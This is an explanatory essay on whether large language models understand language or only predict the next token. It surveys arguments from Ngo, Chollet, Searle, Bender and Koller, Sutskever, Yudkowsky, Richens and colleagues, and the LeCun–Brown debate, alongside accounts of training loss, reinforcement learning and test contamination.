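# Do Large Language Models Understand, or Only Predict the Next Token?

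## The exchange of December 2023 and what a language model is trained to do

A large language model (LLM) learns to process and produce language from very large amounts of text. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train them only to predict the next small piece of a text from the pieces before it. Systems that began this way now translate, write software and hold long conversations, and researchers disagree about whether to call what they do understanding or only very good prediction.

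The disagreement was well under way by early 2023. That year, Mitchell and Krakauer's *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* surveyed a "heated debate" among AI researchers over whether these models understand language, and the physical and social situations it encodes, in any humanlike sense. The answer matters outside philosophy because people use advances or limitations in what machines understand to support claims about how intelligent and safe those machines are (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, *Machine understanding*).

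### The posts of 15 December 2023

Richard Ngo was working at OpenAI at the end of 2023. His governance team focused on forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, according to Manifold, a podcast that interviewed him after he left. On 15 December he wrote on X that the claim "LLMs are just doing next-token prediction without any understanding" was "so clearly false it's no longer worth debating". He predicted that the next version would be that LLMs "are just tools, and lack any intentions or goals", and that people would keep repeating it until well after it had become clearly false. Ngo said that NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, had got him out of his usual circle and talking to people who held both views. He had enjoyed the discussions but no longer knew how to make them productive.

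The post contains no argument and no definition of understanding, so two readers could agree with it for quite different reasons. The first reactions did not supply either. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the post in his newsletter, in *AI #43*, and said he was "rather certain" that Ngo was right, but did not elaborate. A user named Rohit replied to Ngo that the objectionable part was the word "just". This is a good point, because hardly anyone denies that these models predict tokens. The dispute is over what "just" rules out. *Against LLM Reductionism* traces several beliefs to such phrasing, including that nothing sophisticated goes on inside the models, that they rely on rote memory and never infer an abstract rule, and that they are not really improving at unfamiliar tasks. Someone could accept any one of these beliefs and reject the others.

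A newcomer to LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety write, read Ngo's post and asked in *Why do we need an understanding of the real world to predict …* how anyone could find the matter obvious. Suppose, the newcomer wrote, that someone teaches you to count sheep by adding the numbers in two herds, and that every example you see has the form X + Y = Z. After a million examples you are good at continuing "5 + 4 =", but have you learned anything about sheep? One person replied by asking the newcomer to write down some part of the world that a model fails to understand. Whatever the newcomer wrote would be text, this person argued, so a model that predicted text perfectly would have produced it too. This answer works for a perfect predictor, but no actual model is one. The sheep example is also unrepresentative, because the text that real models train on contains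 many sentences about sheep as well as sums.

On the same day as Ngo, François Chollet posted a different account of the question. Chollet, then at Google, created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks. He wrote that too few people understand the distinction between memorisation and understanding. He called it "a very pragmatic behavior distinction", not "some lofty question" such as whether a system has an internal world model (a representation inside the system whose structure matches what it represents). In his view, the distinction depends on whether the system can generalise broadly, which means coping with a wide category of tasks and situations, including ones that nobody foresaw.

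So Chollet was disputing the test, but he has given a verdict elsewhere. In the text that circulated as *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he wrote that the interesting question is whether LLMs can adapt to novelty or are limited to memorising and retrieving. He answered that they cannot adapt, at least until someone adds further machinery, such as a search procedure around the model. In an earlier essay on The Keras Blog, *The limitations of deep learning*, he based his case on embodiment rather than behaviour. He denied that such models understand their input "in any human sense", arguing that human understanding rests on the experience of having a body. A model that reads only text lacks a body however well it does on tests. His 2023 view instead concerns breadth of generalisation, which can grow and which people can measure, so it is much easier to test and a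 future LLM might pass.

*Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023), a position paper from October of that year, used the word "pragmatic" on this subject before Chollet's post, with another meaning. In its "pragmatic perspective", we attribute understanding to other people because doing so helps us predict their behaviour, and we might come to attribute it to a model for the same reason. Chollet's distinction instead concerns what the system can do, whether or not it is useful to say that it understands.

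David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who works on the quantum theory of computation, holds a third view, that understanding means creating explanations. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes science as "seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, criticizing and testing them", and denies that it means extracting theories from data.

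### Tokens and probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, the units that the model predicts in "next-token prediction". A token is usually a word or part of a word. For example, "sheep" might be one token, and "understanding" might become two, "understand" and "ing". The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and each token has a number.

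The network takes in the tokens so far and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. If the text is "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a good model gives a high probability to "Neil", small ones to "a" and "an", and almost none to "window". A separate program then picks one token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

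The Moon example comes from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. Shanahan argues that someone who types those words is, in an important sense, asking the model which words are most likely to follow them, given the statistical distribution of words in the vast public body of English text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to both questions.

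Every step of a language model's computation is arithmetic. *What is an LLM?* (2026), a talk by a computer scientist at a Zen centre, says that there is no magic and that models like GPT are "just doing arithmetic, on a very large scale". Ngo could agree with that, since it describes the operations but leaves open whether they amount to understanding.

### The training loss and pretraining

At the start, the adjustable numbers in the network (its parameters) have random values and its predictions are worthless. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improves them by means of existing text. The training program shows the network a stretch of text, gets its probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that actually came next. The measure of error is the training loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave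 to the right token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive. Over a text of N tokens, the loss is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and the expression after the logarithm is the probability the network assigned to that token given all the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the entire text, so lowering the loss is the same as making the training text more probable under the model.

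After each batch of text, the training program works out for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and other writing. The loss never falls to zero on new text, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way, so the best a model can do is give each possible next token the probability that it actually comes next.

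The loss depends only on the probabilities, not on how the network arrived at them. One network might have stored the string "5 + 4 = 9" because it occurred often, while another might contain a procedure that adds. If both give "9" a probability of 0.99 after "5 + 4 =", their loss on that token is identical. But the network that adds would have a lower loss on a sum that the training text did not contain, such as one with two eight-digit numbers.

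### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* gives an example in which someone asks such a model about a capital city, and the model keeps producing more questions about capitals. This is a reasonable continuation, because such a question often appears in a list of similar ones.

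Developers turn this document-continuer into an assistant by training it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on example conversations in which a user makes a request and an assistant responds well. The model learns the format of a conversation and its own role in it. The loss is normally the same as before, but the training text is now a comparatively small, carefully chosen set of conversations instead of a large part of the internet.

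The reinforcement learning stage changes the task. The model writes a complete answer, and a grader scores it. The grader may be a second network that has learned from people's judgements about which of two answers they prefer, or a program that checks something definite, such as whether code passes its tests. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at an equation and four reach the right solution. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the token choices in those four attempts more likely and those in the other twelve less likely. No existing text supplies the right next token, and an attempt can earn a high score with a sequence of steps that no person ever wrote down. At the time of Ngo's post, developers used this stage mainly to make answers helpful and inoffensive. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, they have applied it on a far larger scale to mathematics,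 programming and other work with checkable results.

The phrase "next-token prediction" is ambiguous. It correctly describes a model's output at every stage, since the network produces a probability for each possible next token even after reinforcement learning. As a description of training, it fits pretraining and instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning. People also use it to suggest that the network contains only statistics about which words follow which, and only this last use conflicts with what Ngo wrote. The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* distinguishes the training task from the inner workings in its title.

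### Training distribution, memorisation and contamination

Ngo's opponents often say that a model has only memorised, and Chollet treated memorisation as the opposite of understanding. Whether a model's answer comes from memory depends on what was in its training data. That data comes from a training distribution, which is the range of possible examples and how often each occurs. Ordinary text contains a huge number of sums with small numbers and few with eight-digit ones. It contains plenty of Python, a popular programming language, and very little code in languages that only a handful of people use. A new test question can therefore be well inside the distribution, such as a new sum of two small numbers, or far outside it. The physicist Sean Carroll said on his podcast, Mindscape, that LLMs are "super good at interpolating between things that they know" and less good at going outside the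 range of their training data. By interpolating he meant filling in between known cases, and he acknowledged that it can produce combinations nobody has made before.

Memorisation means answering by reproducing, or lightly adapting, something from the training data. A wrong answer to an altered version of a common question sometimes reveals it, whereas a correct answer to the common version does not. The chapter *Future of AI* in Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of a riddle about steel and feathers. The familiar version asks which is heavier, a kilo of steel or a kilo of feathers, and the answer is that they weigh the same. When the weights in the question were no longer equal, a model could still give that answer. Chollet asks how far a model understands something if a simple rewording can make it fail. The example is persuasive about that model and that riddle,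 but people reading quickly also fall for altered riddles, so a single mistake cannot establish that a system relies only on memory.

Chollet uses the word "memorisation" more broadly than most people do. In 2024 the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him what it would mean if an LLM scored 80 per cent on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles he had devised to test adaptation to new tasks. Chollet said he would want to know how it got there. If the developers had trained the model on millions or billions of similar puzzles, they would be relying on overlap between the training and test tasks, and the model would still be using memorisation. In this sense, a model can memorise a kind of task without having seen the particular item it is tested on. Other researchers would say that such a model had learned a skill. A good part of the disagreement over LLMs' results on standard tests (benchmarks) comes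 from this difference in usage.

Test contamination, a more mundane problem, occurs when test items leak into the training data. Researchers publish benchmarks on the web for others to use, and programs that collect web pages for training copy them, so the next model is trained on the test items. Developers remove passages that match test items word for word, but this can miss translations, paraphrases, and forum threads that discuss the solutions. Some test makers therefore keep their items secret, and others write new ones after the cutoff date of a model's training data.

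A contaminated score is hard to interpret because the model may have recalled the answer, or it may have worked it out and would have done so without having seen it. For Chollet, an uncontaminated score is not conclusive either, because secret items can closely resemble public ones.

### Three criteria and the evidence they call for

Under Chollet's generalisation criterion, a system understands to the extent that it generalises broadly. The evidence for or against understanding is how well a model performs, by whatever mechanism, on tasks outside its training distribution, when the testers have taken care to exclude contamination and the developers have not prepared it for that type of task.

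The internal-model criterion is that a system understands something if it contains and uses an adequate model of it. Ngo did not commit to this in his post. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng comes close to it in *Does AI Understand the World*, where he concludes from a study of a model that played the board game Othello that LLMs build models of the world and that it makes sense to say they understand it. Test scores can only suggest that such a model exists. To find one, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a given fact (say, which squares of a board are occupied) off the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so researchers also change the activity that seems to encode the fact and check whether the output changes as it should. Ng also relies on behaviour. A model that developers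 have tuned to follow instructions in English will follow them in other languages, which he finds very hard to explain without understanding. Chollet could accept this evidence too, as a modest case of generalisation.

For Deutsch, understanding means having and creating explanations, not only making correct predictions. An almanac can give the right time for every high tide of the year without explaining any of them, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of understanding by this criterion. The relevant evidence is in the details of discoveries: who noticed the problem, where the new idea came from, and whether the result explains why something is so or only gives a correct answer.

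A pocket calculator shows that the criteria can disagree. Its circuits represent numbers and carry digits in a way that matches addition, and it uses them to produce its results, so it arguably understands sums by the internal-model criterion. It fails Chollet's test almost completely because it can do nothing outside arithmetic. It also fails Deutsch's criterion because it contains no explanation of why carrying the one gives the right total.

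## Arguments from the training objective: does predicting text rule understanding out or require it?

Everyone in this dispute agrees on how pretraining works, and some people try to settle the question from that alone, without using test results. One camp argues that a system that only learns to continue text cannot come to understand it, while the other argues that continuing text really well requires understanding it.

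### The Chinese room

The best-known sceptical argument, from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is not about prediction. Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can tell that he did not eat the hamburger, though the story never says so, and Schank's program could also answer questions of this kind. Some people concluded that the program literally understood the stories.

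Searle imagined himself locked in a room with stacks of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in, and he recognises them only by their shapes. With practice his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of them. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either. *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the case to two premises:

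1. If strong AI is true (the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands), then there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.

If both hold, strong AI is false. Critics who make the most common objection, the systems reply, dispute the second premise. They agree that the man understands no Chinese, but argue that he is only one component, like the processor in a computer. The whole system of man, rulebook and notes runs the program, and it might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not know which symbol means hamburger.

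In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, agreed that the man in Searle's thought experiment does not understand Chinese. But he argued that the process running in the man's head may understand it, provided that it meets certain other conditions for understanding. Searle had already argued in his paper that the Chinese "subsystem" knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", and that the only reason to credit it with more is that it passes the test whose adequacy is in question.

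Searle is right that the systems reply does not prove that anything in the room understands Chinese. But his argument requires that nothing there does, and his evidence is that he is not aware of any understanding. The philosopher David Cole, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, asks what happens when the people outside write "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" in Chinese. The answers will not describe Searle, and his beliefs and memories play no part in producing them. So his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence about whether whatever produces the answers understands it.

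Searle later offered a more general version. He argued that programs are purely formal (syntactic), that minds have contents (semantics), and that syntax is not enough for semantics, so programs are not enough for minds. Several critics reply that a running computer is more than syntax because it is a physical system with causes and effects. David Chalmers parodied the argument with a recipe, which is also syntactic. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so by the same reasoning nobody could make a cake by following a recipe. Other critics concede that symbols alone lack meaning but think that a robot with cameras and arms could supply it. Searle answered that the camera's output would reach the man in the room as more digits, which he would understand no better than the Chinese symbols.

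If Searle's argument is sound, it applies equally to an LLM, a chess program and a simulation of every neuron in a brain. The training objective is irrelevant to it, and so are test results, because Searle grants perfect answers from the start. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that LLMs fatally undermine the thought experiment, but a better program cannot do that by itself, since Searle maintained that no formal principles of any kind would be sufficient for understanding. But, as the encyclopedia entry points out, if a system could use language as well as people do in every context and still not "really" understand it, then real understanding would be undetectable and would make no difference to anything we use language for.

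### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that training on form alone cannot teach a language model meaning, a claim that evidence can bear on. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. To understand is to recover i from e, and Bender and Koller argue that because a language model's training data contain only the e's, it has no way to learn which i's belong to them.

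They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, and the octopus can only reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that about similar-sounding messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are and cannot give any useful advice.

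Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) points out that Searle's room passes every test, while the octopus eventually fails one. It also notes that the octopus argument makes only a limited claim, that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose a system that had learned from form alone, without specifying which test or when.

Critics deny that form carries too little information about meaning. A and B write about coconuts because there are coconuts, so the patterns in their messages depend partly on how coconuts behave. Michael adds that passing the octopus test requires only producing the right forms. If B's replies depend in some regular way on A's messages, it is not obvious why a good enough learner could never discover that dependence. When people pressed this point at the conference, Bender replied that the story was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input,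 and so from that of language models, rather than to settle whether the octopus could fool A. That reply protects the thesis from counterexamples, but it also makes the thesis much less of a prediction about what models will be unable to do.

Bender and Koller made one definite prediction. They gave GPT-2 some simple arithmetic problems, which it got wrong, and wrote that such problems were beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". The blogger Gwern Branwen then tried several of their prompts on GPT-3, its larger successor, and it got the arithmetic right. Michael thinks GPT-2's failure was weak evidence anyway. The model had learned to produce plausible web text, and the most plausible text to follow a question is often not the correct answer. Similarly, people write about black sheep more often than their numbers warrant, because ordinary sheep are not worth mentioning.

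In a second, clearer thought experiment from the same paper, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing website GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. Such a model would have no obvious way to learn what any of the programs do. But real repositories are full of tests that pair an input with its expected output, and ordinary text is full of worked sums and of recipes with complaints about how they turned out. The argument is therefore weaker for the data developers actually use than for data that consist only of form.

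"Stochastic parrot" is a more famous phrase for a similar idea. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) credits it to a 2021 paper by Bender and her co-authors. It also reports on the museum's debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a 2023 paper that claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an LLM. The 2021 paper describes a language model as stitching together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilistic information about how they combine and no reference to meaning. It is uncontroversial that the model draws its output from a probability distribution, but critics deny that the probabilities reflect only which forms go together. Knowing that a system's output is a probability doesn't tell us how the system arrived at it. A weather service, for example, gets its probabilities from a simulation of the atmosphere.

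Murray Shanahan makes a more cautious argument about vocabulary. *Talking About Large Language Models* warns against carelessly applying words such as "knows" and "believes" to LLMs. We say that a person believes something partly because the person can check it against the world and change their mind. A bare language model only supplies likely continuations, so on his account it does not literally believe that Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon. Some philosophers would deny that belief requires such contact with the world. Even if it does, Shanahan's argument applies to fewer systems now. He distinguishes the bare model from the larger system around it, and an assistant that searches the web, runs a program and corrects its earlier answer comes closer to his standard than the models he was writing about.

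Asking a model whether it understands does not settle the question. In 2024, the encyclopedia's author asked ChatGPT whether it understood English words, and it answered yes. It also answered yes when asked whether Searle's argument, that running a program is not enough for understanding, applied to it.

### What a very good predictor would need

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued the opposite, using the example of a complicated detective novel with many characters and clues. On the last page, the next word is the murderer's name, which the detective is about to reveal. Sutskever suggests that a system has to have understood the book to predict that word well.

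A model might predict the word that identifies the culprit without following the plot, because its training data included a review that gives away the ending or because it learned that the least suspicious guest in such books is often guilty. A low loss on that word would be good evidence of understanding only if the novel were new and its plot original.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues against the claim that a model which learns from human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a system that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows, which is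 extremely difficult for large numbers. Similarly, people make slips in conversation without effort, but predicting a particular slip takes detailed knowledge of the speaker. He quotes Sutskever's remark that text is a "shadow" of the processes that cause it, and that learning to predict text means learning to predict those processes.

Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as people do, since predicting text is a different task from being a person. His argument supports the internal-model criterion better than any claim that GPTs understand as humans do. It supports the view that, however capable a model becomes, modelling the world further would still improve its predictions.

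The argument from compression reaches a similar conclusion more formally. Anyone with a good predictor can compress a file by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits. This is the training loss in different units, so a model with a lower loss compresses the text into fewer bits. If the text follows a rule, the most compact description of a large amount of it will state the rule once instead of listing its results. The size of the predictor must also count, because otherwise one could "compress" a library by storing all of it inside the predictor.

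### A worked example

If "85" is a single token, a model that gives it a probability of 0.1 after the text "37 + 48 =" has a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). A model that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 nats. When the models are used for compression, encoding the answer takes 3.3 bits with the first and 0.07 with the second.

One way to get from 2.30 to 0.05 is to store the answers. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a table of all their sums has 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries. A large network could easily hold that table, and the web probably contains most of the sums. For five-digit numbers the table has 8.1 billion entries, and for ten-digit numbers it has 8.1 × 10¹⁹. Nearly all of those sums are missing from the training text, so the network has no examples of them to store. Children learn to add column by column and carry, which requires only the 100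 sums of single digits, however long the numbers are. This method takes far less space than the table and works on sums that nobody has written down. It is the best argument that prediction leads to something more than memory.

However, a network can improve a great deal without learning the method. Suppose that it has picked up that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 gives a number ending in 5, and that the total here is somewhere near 85. It might then divide its probability equally between 75, 85 and 95. Its loss is −ln(1/3), or 1.10 nats, which is already more than half of the possible improvement, and it has not carried anything. (Anthropic's researchers later found one of the company's models combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit, though it combined them well enough to get the right answer.)

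How often sums appear in the training text matters too. If one token in a million is the answer to a sum like this, learning addition perfectly lowers the average loss by only about 0.000002 nats. Solving the mystery in the detective novel also lowers the average loss very little. With six equally likely suspects, a model that uses none of the clues has a loss of 1.79 nats on the murderer's name. Averaged over a book of 100,000 tokens, that is about 0.00002 nats per token, and there are usually easier ways to gain as much, such as predicting the author's commas slightly better.

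### From the best predictor to a trained model

Sutskever's and Yudkowsky's arguments are convincing about a perfect predictor, or one that keeps improving without limit. They apply to an existing model only if training brought it close to that ideal in the respects that matter, which is open to question. The network, the text and the budget are all limited, and training can stop at a mixture of shortcuts that no small change to the parameters improves.

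A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made this objection, arguing that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function would ideally favour. On a popular theory of the brain, people also minimise prediction error, and a brain that could foresee lottery numbers would do better by that measure, but nobody infers that brains can foresee them. Both brains and networks have limited resources, and they use them where a little effort improves many predictions. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to refute the idea of a ceiling at human level, which the commenter agreed was wrong.

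Another comment describes a case where training would produce nothing like the ideal predictor. A cryptographic hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the training data contain hashes, each followed by the text it came from. In principle, a network could lower its loss by guessing likely texts, hashing them and using the results to predict the hash. In practice, its guesses would almost never be right, so training would instead push it towards giving every possible character of the hash the same probability.

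The argument that predicting text requires understanding holds only if text that depends on the process in question is common, the network can represent a compact description of that process, and shortcuts fail often enough to noticeably increase the training loss. These conditions hold for English grammar and small sums but fail for hashes. Most cases people care about, such as whether a model understands a disease or a legal dispute, are somewhere in between, and we cannot infer the answer for them from the training objective. We should probably expect real models of some things and shallow tricks for others, sometimes within one network.

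### What a system was optimised for and what it computes

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that people who call an LLM "just a next-token predictor" are confusing levels. Evolution selected human genes for survival and reproduction, and those genes build a brain that learns by its own methods. According to the theory of predictive coding, the most important of these is predicting the next bit of sensory input and adjusting when the prediction is wrong. This learning produces procedures such as carrying the one, which people use to do sums without thinking about reproduction or what the teacher will say next. In Alexander's analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution, next-token prediction to sensory prediction, and whatever the trained network computes to the procedures people use.

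The argument is effective against the inference that a network must contain only statistics about tokens because training scored it on next-token predictions. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, and they still think about other things. Alexander's example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy goes further, because evolution shaped the monk's brain for reproduction, yet it works against reproduction.

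The parallel with the brain is looser. Predictive coding is an influential theory, not an established fact about all learning, and Alexander calls the resemblance close but inexact. An LLM also outputs predictions (or at least probabilities) at every step, whereas a person doing a sum outputs nothing that looks like reproduction. Alexander's view that the inside of an AI "probably looks like a world-model" is a claim about the bottom level, and nothing at the higher levels can establish it. Even if optimising a network for prediction does not limit it to superficial statistics, it does not guarantee a deep model of the world either, so we have to examine the network to find out what it has learned.

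### Whether the reinforcement learning stage changes the argument

Alexander was prompted by an article in which Kelsey Piper explained that today's AIs are more than next-token predictors, partly because of the training that comes after pretraining. Commenters objected that this training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. Both are partly right. Suppose that three in every hundred texts containing "37 + 48 =" give a wrong answer. The best predictor of text gives "85" a probability of 0.97, because that is how often people write it. If a program then rewards the model for correct answers, the best strategy is to give "85" a probability of 1. The network still produces a probability for each token, but that probability is now a tendency to act in a certain way rather than a forecast of what people write.

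So current models were not trained only to predict the next token, but the commenters have a point about where the ability comes from. This kind of training starts with the pretrained network, and if that network never produced a correct solution, there would be nothing to reward. Rewarding correct answers also doesn't guarantee understanding, because the grader checks only the result and a shortcut may get the same score.

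Searle's argument is unaffected, since a model after this stage is still a program. Bender and Koller, however, define a language model as a system trained only on predicting strings, so their thesis does not cover a model that has also written millions of programs and learned from whether they ran. They also allow intents to be about abstract things such as bank accounts and computer file systems, and the result of running a program gives the model direct contact with things of that kind. This answers the possible objection that a report of success or failure is just more form, but only for those abstract things and not for physical ones such as bears.

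### A theorem about agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved mathematically that, under certain assumptions, an agent (a system that carries out tasks) cannot become good at a wide range of multi-step goals without learning how its environment works.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. There are at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal, and the goal and what has happened so far determine its actions. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could meet its goal either by repairing a machine step by step or by finding an engineer. The agent must also be competent, meaning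 that for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1, its chance of success is always at least 90 per cent of the best possible.

A world model here means an estimate, for every state and action, of how likely each possible next state is. Let p be the true probability of one such transition. The theorem is that the agent's choices determine an estimate of p with an error of at most

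$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth for an agent that can handle goals with 51 subgoals, and within about 0.03 for one that can handle 501. Relative to the probability, the guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the error with 51 subgoals could be nearly 0.007, about seven times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

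In the proof, an observer gives the agent a choice between two goals and sees which one it pursues. For example, if a lever sometimes opens a door, the observer can ask the agent to get either at least 20 openings in 50 pulls or fewer than 20. Each option requires a different first move, which shows the agent's choice. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome, so by changing the threshold and noting where the choice switches, the observer can work out how often the lever opens the door. The method doesn't depend on how the agent was built or on its internal activity.

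A second theorem in the paper covers agents that pursue only immediate results, meaning goals that must be met right after the first action. Such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. It only has to pick the best action, and the same action can be best whether it works nearly always or hardly ever. The theorem doesn't settle anything about next-token prediction in pretraining, although that also looks one step ahead. A model in pretraining does not act on an environment, and it is learning to output the probabilities that such an agent can do without.

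Richens and colleagues also tested the method in small artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error as long as the agents did well on average. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which fail at some things unpredictably.

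This theorem falls well short of showing that LLMs understand. Nobody has shown that an LLM meets the competence condition in any environment as rich as an office or a hospital. The proof also requires the agent to see the complete state of its environment, which no assistant does, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result toward agents that see only part of it. More importantly, the theorem establishes that the information is in the agent's choices, so that someone with the right algorithm could extract it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown that the agent uses a world model, for instance to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what it knows. The internal-model criterion requires a system both to contain an adequate model and to use it. The theorem supports only the first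 requirement, in a rather weak sense of "contain". Deutsch would also not count a table of transition probabilities as understanding, because it explains nothing.

### LeCun and Brown, November 2025

Yann LeCun and Adam Brown debated these questions in Brooklyn on 16 November 2025, at an event in Pioneer Works' *Scientific Controversies* series. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Brown is a physicist who leads a research team at Google DeepMind. When the moderator, Janna Levin, asked whether LLMs understand meaning, Brown answered yes and LeCun answered "sort of", according to summaries by Thoughtful Technologist and TeamDay. The first-hand record is Pioneer Works' video of the event, *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*.

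Brown made the same argument as Sutskever and Alexander, with more recent evidence. The Decoder reports that he compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule produces great complexity at a large enough scale. He pointed to models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and to research that finds circuits for mathematics that nobody programmed into the networks. When LeCun complained about how much data the models need, Brown replied that efficiency is separate from ability. According to TeamDay, he mentioned that a cat learns to walk in a week and a human in about a year.

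LeCun supports his complaint by comparing how much data an LLM and a child take in. An LLM trains on about 30 trillion words or tokens, roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, has taken in about the same number of bytes. (The Decoder gives 20 megabytes a second, which would bring the child's total to 10¹⁵.) The child understands gravity and knows that hidden objects still exist, yet we have no robot that can clear a dinner table. Bytes are a crude measure because much of what the eye takes in is repetition, but the difference in manual skill between the child and the robots is real. LeCun also argued that predicting tokens works because a vocabulary is finite, whereas nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video and give each possibility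 a probability. He wants systems that predict an abstract description of what comes next and leave out the details.

LeCun left Meta soon afterwards to pursue this at a new company, and he has continued to criticize LLMs. In a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, he said that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)). He also said that LLMs are "completely helpless" in the physical world (The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026)).

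LeCun does not, however, object to prediction as a way to learn. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he said that the whole idea of self-supervised learning, the family of methods to which pretraining belongs, is that by learning to predict, a system "can understand the underlying structure of what it is trained on". He and Brown therefore agree that learning to predict can produce understanding, which Bender and Koller deny for text, but they differ over how much of the world's structure text contains. Searle would have denied it for video as well. LeCun predicts that an LLM will never clear a dinner table and load a dishwasher, so an LLM that did would count against his view. If a robot does manage it with an LLM that has also trained on video and on its own movements, people will no doubt argue about whether that is still an LLM.

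## Chollet's criterion: understanding as broad rather than local generalisation

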